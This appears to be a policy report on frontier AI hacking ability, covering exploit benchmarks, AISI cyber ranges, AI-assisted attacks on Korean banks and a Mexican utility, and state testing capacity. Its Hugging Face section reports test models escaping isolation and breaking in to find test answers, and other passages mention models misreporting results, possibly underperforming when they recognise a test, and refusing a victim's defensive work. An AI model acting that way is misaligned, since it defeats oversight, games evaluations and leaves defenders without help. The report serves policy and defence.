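Puzzles also leave out most of the work of a break-in. Each one tests a few skills in isolation and is designed to have a solution. An intruder at a bank may find no way in, and may have to link dozens of steps across many machines.

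### Finding flaws in real software

Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so testers can't tell what share of them a model has missed. They can instead measure how many known flaws it finds. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test does this with 1,829 published vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, found 89.6% of them, and that the company's Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Because these vulnerabilities are public, some may have been described in the models' training data.

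Testing models on undiscovered flaws avoids this problem. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as Mythos 5.1, even though earlier rounds had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved defenders, found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

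The gain in ability since April is hard to measure because counts of new flaws also depend on effort. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, looked at serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. However, Anthropic had offered Project Glasswing's partners up to $100 million in free use of its models. A company that searches ten times as much code with an equally good tool will find more flaws, so the surge may partly reflect spending.

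The maintainers of the code library curl had reportedly searched it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. This may mean that Mythos Preview was no better at finding flaws or that few flaws were left, and results from one program aren't enough to tell which.

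Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very capable at finding flaws, perhaps comparable to an elite human researcher, but that earlier models were already very good. It thinks the model improved less at finding flaws than at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. That could matter a great deal in practice, because a shortage of people to check reports delays many repairs.

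Researchers could measure the gain with a fairly simple experiment. They would give an old model and a new one the same budget and the same unexamined code, then have people check every report without knowing which model wrote it.

### What smaller models can do with a hint

Small open-weight models did well in an April test by the security firm Aisle, but the test pointed them to the flaws. How much such a hint helps depends on how often a model raises false alarms.

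In a hypothetical program of 10,000 blocks of code, one block contains a flaw. A small model always recognises the flaw, but it also wrongly reports one in twenty of the sound blocks, so searching the whole program will produce one true report and about 500 false ones. A stronger model that also recognises the flaw, but wrongly reports only one sound block in a thousand, will produce about ten false reports. Both models would get full marks on a test that showed them only the flawed block, but only the second would be much use to a software company with two people to check reports.

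An attacker may have the same trouble with false alarms, but can run a cheap model many times and use a second program to test the model's reports. American Banker reported that Aisle's founder, Stanislav Fort, argues that hacking ability is "jagged", meaning it does not rise smoothly with a model's size or price. Aisle's test supports his claim only for analysing a known flaw.

Anthropic's own cheaper models provide better evidence, because the company tests them without pointing them to a flaw. It runs them on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. In an evaluation of this kind in July, its Opus 5 model came close to the more expensive Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind at turning them into exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears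 Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*. Cheaper models therefore seem to gain the ability to find flaws sooner than the ability to exploit them.

### Writing working exploits

The evidence of a large gain is much stronger for writing exploits, because researchers can give each model the same flaws and count how many it turns into a break-in. Anthropic did this with flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6, the company's model from February 2026, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. In April, Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. As in Anthropic's test with recent patches, the model did not have to break into the whole browser.

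ExploitGym covers a wider range of software. Researchers at four universities and institutes, including Berkeley, built it from 898 real flaws that already have patches, with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the standard test, as Anthropic describes it, the model receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an example that triggers it. It has two hours to gain unauthorized access and retrieve a secret piece of text. Another model then checks that the first used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

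The test therefore leaves out the search for a flaw. The standard version also turns off some of the protections that real systems use to make flaws harder to exploit. Another test, ExploitBench, keeps the usual protections on, but it covers only 41 flaws, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It gives partial credit for each of 16 levels of control, so it also measures progress that falls short of a complete exploit.

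In November, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, Bot Mutiny reported. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws allow a complete exploit under the standard conditions. If OpenAI tested under those conditions and the true figure is 65%, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about three-quarters of the flaws it could have, and GPT-5.6 Cyber about half.

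OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux operating system. The model reproduced 1,724 known flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in July. Both models used the same supporting software, so the difference was not due to better tools.

These scores measure abilities that some customers cannot use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. When a customer asks Fable, the public version, to write an exploit, its filters are meant to pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. An attacker who got past the filters or stole the model would have the abilities that the Mythos scores measure.

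### A jump or a trend

Epoch AI also examined whether Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier progress would have predicted. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into a single index and plotted models' scores against their dates. In April, Mythos Preview reached a level that the trend since early 2025 would have predicted for November, which put it about seven months ahead. The 90% interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model from the same spring, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

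Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people saw little difference between the two models. Several early comparisons used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Others used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April.

Meserole, by contrast, told Congress that the new abilities followed "a longstanding trendline" and were not a sudden jump. Part of his evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models reached about 80% by early 2026, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%.

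His other evidence is about finding flaws. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent found and patched one flaw in SQLite, a common database program, during a US government competition. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley used that year's leading models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source projects, and Google's Big Sleep agent later found about 20.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Meserole's evidence is mainly about programming and finding flaws. Epoch AI also doubts that there was a clear jump in finding flaws, but it reports one in writing exploits. Meserole's main evidence on exploits is Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench, a benchmark that is too easy to show how large the improvement was. Epoch AI therefore has the better case on exploits, and the Firefox results support it.

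Two other accounts fall in between. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes an accelerating trend with a notable jump already in February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 almost always failed the Firefox exploit test, so any jump in February must have been mostly in other skills. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. But he considers that renewed ability a break in itself, and thinks models have crossed a threshold where their hacking skills are "quite scary".

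The difference matters for policy mainly because it affects how much warning officials get. If ability follows a steady trend, they can estimate what next year's models will do and tell banks to prepare. But if it sometimes jumps by seven months of progress, they need to test each new model, because the previous model's scores won't be enough to predict what the new one can do.

### Attacks on simulated networks

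A break-in usually continues after the first exploit. An intruder who has taken control of a bank's upload server still has to find and gain access to the machines that hold customer accounts. To test whether a model can do this, researchers build practice networks, called cyber ranges, and have the model plan and carry out a whole attack on its own.

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The builders included a route for the model to find. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

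Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. The table gives the results in order of publication.

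| Range | Model | Published | Result | Budget or median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Completed 0 of 10 attempts; average of 16 steps out of 32 | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Completed 3 of 10; average of 22 steps | 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first result | April 2026 | Not completed | 100 million tokens per attempt |
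| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later result | By June 2026 | Completed 3 of 10 | — |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Failed every attempt | — |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Completed 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Completed 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours and $168 |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is more certain, because twelve successes in twelve attempts rule out a rate much below 74%. But all twelve attempts were on the same network, which may have a weakness that other companies' networks lack.

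The first Cooling Tower result is weak evidence of how well Mythos Preview can attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before that equipment. The later result is more worrying for utilities. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed the whole range three times, while every other model AISI had tested failed all ten attempts.

CyScenarioBench, a test by the security firm Irregular, also requires models to carry out complete attacks. In June, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a predecessor of the current Gemini 4, had earlier scored zero.

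On Zero Energy, both Astra models applied known techniques but also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as evidence of "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". The results also support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber risk. One criterion for that rating is the ability to plan and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

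A mistake in the setup made the test easier than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no passwords but started with more access to internal systems than they should have had. AISI considers this roughly equivalent to the access of an intruder who already has a foothold inside the company. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the models can move through a network than of whether they can get into one from the internet. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

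AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards. A customer with an ordinary account therefore could not expect the same results.

### Missing defenders and limited budgets

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no people watching for an attack. In The Last Ones, a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm, so it could try one approach after another. A real intruder who did the same might lose access within minutes.

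The faster an attacker works, the more likely it is to finish before anyone notices. Suppose a bank's security staff have a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour. An intruder who needs 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, would have about a 1% chance of finishing unnoticed. The chance would be about 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and about 57% at its best time of 5 hours and 18 minutes. The 10% is invented, and real detection rates vary enormously, but the calculation shows why GPT-6.2 Astra may be considerably more dangerous than its predecessor even though both completed the range every time.

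The lack of defenders in the tests matters less for a small water utility with nobody watching its network at night. The AI Security Institute concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. The tests may be fairly realistic for operators with weak defences, although the Zero Energy network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Its small size gave the models less to search, but also fewer ways in.

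Limited test budgets can make models look less capable than they are. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions. A criminal group or a government could pay for longer runs and try different instructions if the target were valuable enough.

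An attacker can also try more than once. If a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. An average success rate therefore understates what a patient attacker could achieve, unless a failed attempt alerts the defenders or leads them to fix the weakness. Thesis9 reported that AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, but not of the danger to a company with good security staff.

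The most informative next test would include a working security team. Researchers would have several developers' models, some older models and a few skilled human hackers attack copies of the same network from outside, while the team defended it without knowing when an attack would start. The researchers would repeat the test with small and large budgets and record how often each attacker reached its goal before the defenders removed it. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and it now plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy. If the best models matched the human hackers for a few hundred dollars a run, even well-defended banks would have reason to worry. If the defenders usually caught the models within the first hour, the danger would be mainly to operators that have nobody monitoring their networks.

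## Whether these abilities have caused damage

Attackers have used AI to steal from South Korean financial firms and to break into the office network of a Mexican water utility. As far as investigators have reported, none of these attacks shut down a bank or cut off anyone's water. The known damage is much smaller than officials feared in April, but nobody knows how many other attacks victims have kept secret, or how many of those involved AI.

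### How one break-in could spread through finance

Banks share suppliers, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. If 400 banks use the upload program, an intruder with a working exploit can try it on all of them in an afternoon. An intruder who breaks into the software company instead can hide malicious code in the next update, which the banks will then install. North Korean hackers used doctored software in this way to steal $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency, the largest single financial theft ever reported, according to *Now Live*, the introduction to security company CrowdStrike's 2026 report on threats to finance. That theft came before Mythos Preview, but a model that searches suppliers' code for flaws could make similar thefts easier.

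A cyberattack on one bank can also harm banks that weren't attacked, because they depend on its payments. Suppose a bank expects $50 million from another bank at noon and needs it to make a $45 million payment at two o'clock. If an attack stops the first payment, the bank has to borrow the money or delay its own payment. If it delays, the bank it owes may face the same problem. The Federal Reserve can lend to banks that run short, so an outage of a few hours need not cause any of them to fail. An attack on Fedwire would be much worse because it would affect thousands of institutions at once.

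Fear can spread quickly from one bank to others. If customers of one bank see wrong balances for two days and hear that an AI did it, customers of other banks may withdraw their money too, and no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day because of its investment losses, with no cyberattack involved. Altered records are more dangerous than a simple outage because the bank must work out what it owes to whom before it can reopen.

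### How an attack on equipment differs from data theft

Stealing a water utility's customer records causes harm later, through fraud or blackmail, but does not interrupt the water supply. An intruder who reaches the utility's operational technology can cause low pressure, untreated water or a burnt-out pump that takes months to replace.

This kind of attack is also harder. The intruder usually starts in the office network and has to find a way to the control systems, and then needs to know what each pump does and which changes the staff would notice. Some safety devices are mechanical, so nobody can switch them off over a network, and staff can often run equipment by hand.

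An intruder can still stop a physical service without touching the equipment. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline for several days after criminals locked its office computers. A hospital that loses its patient records may have to turn ambulances away even though its scanners work.

### The first intrusions run largely by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about thirty organisations, including financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, while Claude did 80–90% of the work.

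Claude sometimes invented passwords, or presented public information as a secret it had extracted. Anthropic thinks such errors are still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company did not name the victims, and outsiders largely have to rely on its account of what happened. The damage was mainly stolen information, which is hard to put a price on.

A few months later, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. In January 2026 the attacker also got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, a company that sells protection for industrial equipment, reports that Claude identified a server linking the office network to the control systems and rated it a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no interest in those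 systems. Claude then tried to guess the password and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

Dragos concluded that the models gave the attacker no new abilities against industrial equipment. They used well-known techniques, but cut the time needed to build attack tools from days or weeks to hours and pointed the attacker to equipment that someone without industrial knowledge might have overlooked. The finding that they added no new abilities may already be out of date, because Mythos Preview has since completed the AI Security Institute's Cooling Tower range, which includes industrial equipment.

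### Theft from South Korean banks and hospitals

The clearest case of AI-assisted attacks on banks came to light in South Korea on 30 September 2026. CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of the AI sessions. The records indicated that an inexperienced hacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese AI security-testing tool, together with large language models. When a reporter asked what the AI had enabled the hacker to do, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers replied "All of it" (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*).

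Meyers also blamed the banks' "poor hygiene". The hacker got into several firms through systems for employees and loan brokers, which the firms may not have tested as thoroughly as their core banking platforms. One of the techniques, an attack on the databases behind websites, is decades old. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reported that regulators had found security deficiencies at 130 of 555 financial firms by 8 October. The attacks are good evidence that AI can make an unskilled person dangerous to a badly protected firm, but they did not require the exploit-writing skill of the newest models.

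The losses were modest. By 5 November the Financial Services Commission had counted 40 data leaks at 37 firms, including four commercial banks, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). Thieves had taken about 1 billion won ($745,000) from some of the smaller firms, but no customer lost money. The commission did not say that attackers had used AI in all 40 cases. Officials said in October that the leaked data included names and resident registration numbers, but in November they said it included neither.

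American rules would have applied to only part of this attack. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the hacker probably used Claude Code as well as the Chinese tool. A federal testing mandate could cover the models behind Claude Code, but the hacker might have carried out the attack with other models.

Hospitals were among the victims in a separate Korean case. Seoul police accuse seven people of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal data and other records from more than 90 organisations, and of using AI against 60 of them, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). The group allegedly demanded 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 victims. Police described theft and extortion but no interruption to treatment. The alleged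 ringleader had carried out mock attacks for a security company, so AI probably helped the group more by speeding up its work than by supplying knowledge.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident began with a test at OpenAI, not with a criminal. The company was testing how well several of its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than its customers get and an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release.

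Over several days, copies of the model ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They exploited flaws that Hugging Face did not know about. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. In late May, one of its teams had seen a model get unauthorised internet access, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious it was.

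The damage was small, and OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected. But the incident is stronger evidence of what models can do than the damage suggests, because no person directed the attack and the target, Hugging Face, is a working company rather than an imitation like the AI Security Institute's ranges. A duty to test models before they go on sale would not have covered the main model, which was not headed for release. The incident prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous model's shutdown, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026) from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

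Safeguards also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face first tried to fight the intrusion with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they "refused a large part of that work", Fortune (2026) reported. The company switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A bank under attack could have the same problem if it relies on a model whose safeguards cannot distinguish its staff from an intruder.

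### The PHP flaws of October

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers published emergency patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a web server. OpenAI called the flaws "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said frontier AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

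Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, gives a slightly different history. Researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. Earlier this year, a team at the security firm Calif built working exploits with help from AI. If this is right, the AI contributed mainly to writing exploits, where models have improved most, and an old bug can suddenly become dangerous without any change to the software.

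Attackers first tried to exploit the flaw on 17 October, four days before the maintainers released a patch, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). The internet company Cloudflare saw hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours of the announcement and millions by the next day. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

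The precautions also caused disruption. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reported in December that Japanese banks and airlines had taken services offline, and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation had temporarily limited access to their sites.

Some attacks succeeded. On 25 October the Israeli security company Dream observed an attacker, probably linked to China, who had taken control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. All ran firewall software from one large vendor. Three were in a network affiliated with the US government, where the attacker stole login credentials, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls*, counts two servers in that network.

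Dream's case is the best public evidence so far that criminals or spies are using AI to write serious exploits. The attacker built an exploit for this particular firewall within about four days of the patch, rather than copying a published one. Dream inferred the use of AI from the style of the attacker's programs and from tools on the attacker's machines, including Claude Code and software set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. This is fairly good evidence that the attacker had AI help, but it does not show how much of the exploit the AI wrote.

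Even so, 25 servers is a tiny fraction of the millions that run PHP. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of a mass attack, and Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted one. The danger has not entirely passed. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reported that a suspected North Korean group was also probing 216 systems that were not fully patched, some at financial institutions. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described a related flaw that gives attackers another way to carry out the same attack.

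Security specialists still disagree about whether the alarm was justified. Hurried patching may have prevented a disaster, or the flaws may have been too hard to exploit on most websites. The German official's remark supports the second explanation, but a team at the security startup Tolmo built a working exploit in less than a day, so the difficulty would not have delayed a skilled attacker for long.

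### The outages of November

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. According to the Associated Press, the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures. But the Director of National Intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

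AI can therefore cause damage without helping attackers, because it finds flaws faster than organisations can safely fix them. A count of cyberattacks would not include this damage. However, officials have tied only the NSA's outage to patching, so it would be a mistake to blame patching for the whole cluster.

### The time from publication to attack

Attackers now often try to exploit a flaw within a day or two of its publication. In the 2020 analysis that Xiao and colleagues cited, they took a month or more to exploit most flaws. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* finds that, among flaws with a public proof of concept (a published demonstration of how to exploit the flaw), 88% of exploitation in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of release.

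The two findings are not directly comparable. A published demonstration makes an attack much easier, with or without AI, and CrowdStrike's figure covers only flaws with a published demonstration. Not every early attempt is a break-in, either. When a researcher published a demonstration for a Linux flaw on 29 April, CrowdStrike saw attackers and others using it widely the next day, but about 94% of the activity in the first 24 hours looked like testing. After another flaw, React2Shell, was disclosed, the company's analysts followed up more than 800 signs of attack at over 80 victims in four days.

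AI probably explains some of the acceleration, since the best models can quickly turn a patch into an exploit. But attackers were getting faster before such models existed, and CrowdStrike's figure doesn't show how much AI has contributed. The cause matters little to a small bank that needs four weeks to install a patch.

### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors are more worried than the losses so far would suggest. Three people told Anand and colleagues that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because the two central banks fear AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had thought. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese models, and whether they use AI agents for defence and can control them. A senior executive at a large European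 bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months, or by about April 2027.

These accounts of what institutions think come from unnamed people, and none includes an estimate of how likely a crisis is. They are also hard to reconcile with Bessent's public assurance in November that Americans need not worry. Still, supervisors see confidential reports of attacks on banks and evidently remain concerned. Their emphasis on recovery suggests that they expect some attacks to succeed whatever banks do to prevent them.

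### Why the damage is hard to count

Companies have good reasons to hide a break-in. A bank that admits one may lose depositors, and a hospital may face lawsuits. Even when victims come forward, investigators often cannot identify the attackers. They had done so in only two of 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial companies since 2024, according to *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (The Korea Times, 2026). *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike thinks the hacker in the recent Korean attacks may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong but cannot confirm it.

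An attacker's use of AI leaves few clear traces on a victim's computers. Anthropic found the espionage campaign because the group was using Anthropic's own service, but no developer can see what a group does with an open-weight model on its own machines. Investigators then have to guess whether AI was used from clues such as the format of an intruder's commands, and they can get other details of an attack wrong. The security company Palo Alto Networks first said that attackers with AI agents had used the PHP flaws to break into a European government agency, but it later withdrew the claim about the PHP flaws, according to an update by The Hacker News.

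Errors can also inflate the numbers. A victim may blame AI rather than admit to a weak password, and a security company may overstate AI's role to sell a product. Public databases do not always correct for this. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence about the Monterrey attack.

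The number of known AI-assisted attacks can rise even when the number of actual attacks does not. Suppose AI helps with 100 attacks on banks every year. In the first year, victims report 20% of them and investigators recognise the AI in a quarter of those, which makes five known cases. In the second year, victims report 40% and investigators recognise the AI in half of those, so known cases quadruple to 20. Known cases could just as easily fall without any drop in attacks if attackers switch to models that leave fewer traces.

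Prevented harm is even harder to measure. If banks patch a flaw in time, nobody can say how much an attacker would have stolen. The small losses since April therefore don't prove whether Anthropic was right to hold back Mythos Preview.

### Incident data that would settle the question

US banks already have to notify their regulator within 36 hours of a serious computer incident. But the rule does not specify what the notice must contain, and regulators keep the notices confidential. A useful system would also cover utilities and hospitals, and would include a sample of failed attacks. Each report would include how the intruder got in, whether a patch was available, how long the intruder went unnoticed, what the attack cost and any evidence that the intruder used AI. Regulators could publish the totals without naming the victims, and AI developers could check the reports against accounts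 they had banned.

Comparing different kinds of attack would help separate the effect of AI from that of better reporting. Models have become much better at writing exploits but are little help in bribing an employee. If break-ins through software flaws rose sharply in the months after each capable model came out, while bribery cases stayed level, the models would be the most likely cause. If both rose together, victims had probably just become more willing to report attacks.

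The damage each attack does matters as much as the number of attacks. Thousands of extra attempts that steal little would justify better defences at weak firms, but hardly new federal rules for AI developers. A few long shutdowns at well-defended banks or utilities would be a much stronger reason for such rules, if investigators proved that the attackers got in using AI-written exploits.

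## Whether government can test models well and keep the results safe

A testing mandate would do little good if officials measured models badly, and could do harm if someone stole their findings. The NSA has skilled hackers and secure buildings, but it also uses software flaws to gather intelligence. CAISI does not gather intelligence, but it has a budget of about $10 million a year and no permanent director.

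### Why a test shows only a minimum

When a model breaks into a practice network, testers learn that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with different tools or instructions, or a larger budget.

Some of the uncertainty comes from chance. If a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of its attempts, testers who run ten attempts have an 82% chance of seeing no successes. They may then report that the model can't carry out the attack, although a criminal who tried 200 times would almost certainly succeed. Testers would need about 150 failures in a row to rule out a 2% success rate with 95% confidence. The median GPT-6 Astra run on the Zero Energy range cost $429, so 150 attempts at that price would cost about $64,000, which a government can afford.

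Testers find it harder to account for better tools. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives it tools and organises its work. Testers have to try different setups to find the most a model can do. According to IAPS, weaker models have outperformed stronger ones when developers built them into systems designed for the task. Government testers with 30 days may miss a setup that attackers discover after six months. They also can't always tell whether a model underperformed because it recognised the test.

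Officials can act on a high score even if it shows only the minimum a model can do, but a low score is much weaker grounds for telling banks they can relax.

### Why thresholds go out of date

If every new model soon exceeds the NSA's threshold, officials will have to review all of them, including many that add nothing to what attackers already have. A model below the threshold can also become dangerous later if someone builds better scaffolding for it.

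Hacking tests can also become outdated quickly. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and both Astra models beat it in the first published results. The Institute for Progress expects tests to run for many years before needing major updates, which seems too optimistic for hacking. A testing agency therefore has to keep building harder tests, which makes the work more expensive than the think tank's estimate implies.

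One remedy is to set the threshold relative to existing models instead of at a fixed score. Ball and Frazier's proposal, for example, covers models with materially new capabilities. The agency would still need to update the comparison as new models came out, but it could stop reviewing models that were no more capable than those anyone could already download.

### When a changed model needs a new test

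After a test, a developer can train the model further, connect it to new tools or let it work longer on each task, and any of these changes may make it better at hacking. Officials who had tested only the early internal version of Mythos Preview would have underestimated the version Anthropic gave its partners.

New York's law partly addresses this. Developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But publishing a report does not test the model, and a full government review of every update would also delay improvements to the safeguards. It would be more practical to run a short standard test after each substantial change and repeat the full review only if the score rose.

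Outsiders can also modify an open-weight model without telling its developer. The New York governor's signing statement for the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets a developer's incident report describe the limits of what the developer knows about a model that an unaffiliated party has changed. Testers of open-weight models should therefore make the most likely changes themselves, starting with removing safeguards.

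### What the agencies have to work with

CAISI's annual allocation is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's total annual funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would raise this to $27 million, but officials prepared it before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The institute estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for all its tasks, which also include testing models for biological dangers and studying foreign AI.

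Computing power would take less than $6 million of the $84 million, based on the percentages in that estimate. That share would pay for about 13,000 Zero Energy runs at GPT-6 Astra's median cost. Skilled people are probably scarcer than machines, because someone has to design the tests, improve the scaffolding and read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it failed only because a question was faulty.

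CAISI has a cyber team that tests how well models find flaws, write exploits and automate attacks. But at the end of September, none of the centre's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. (The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) One CAISI director lost the job within days of getting it in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in.

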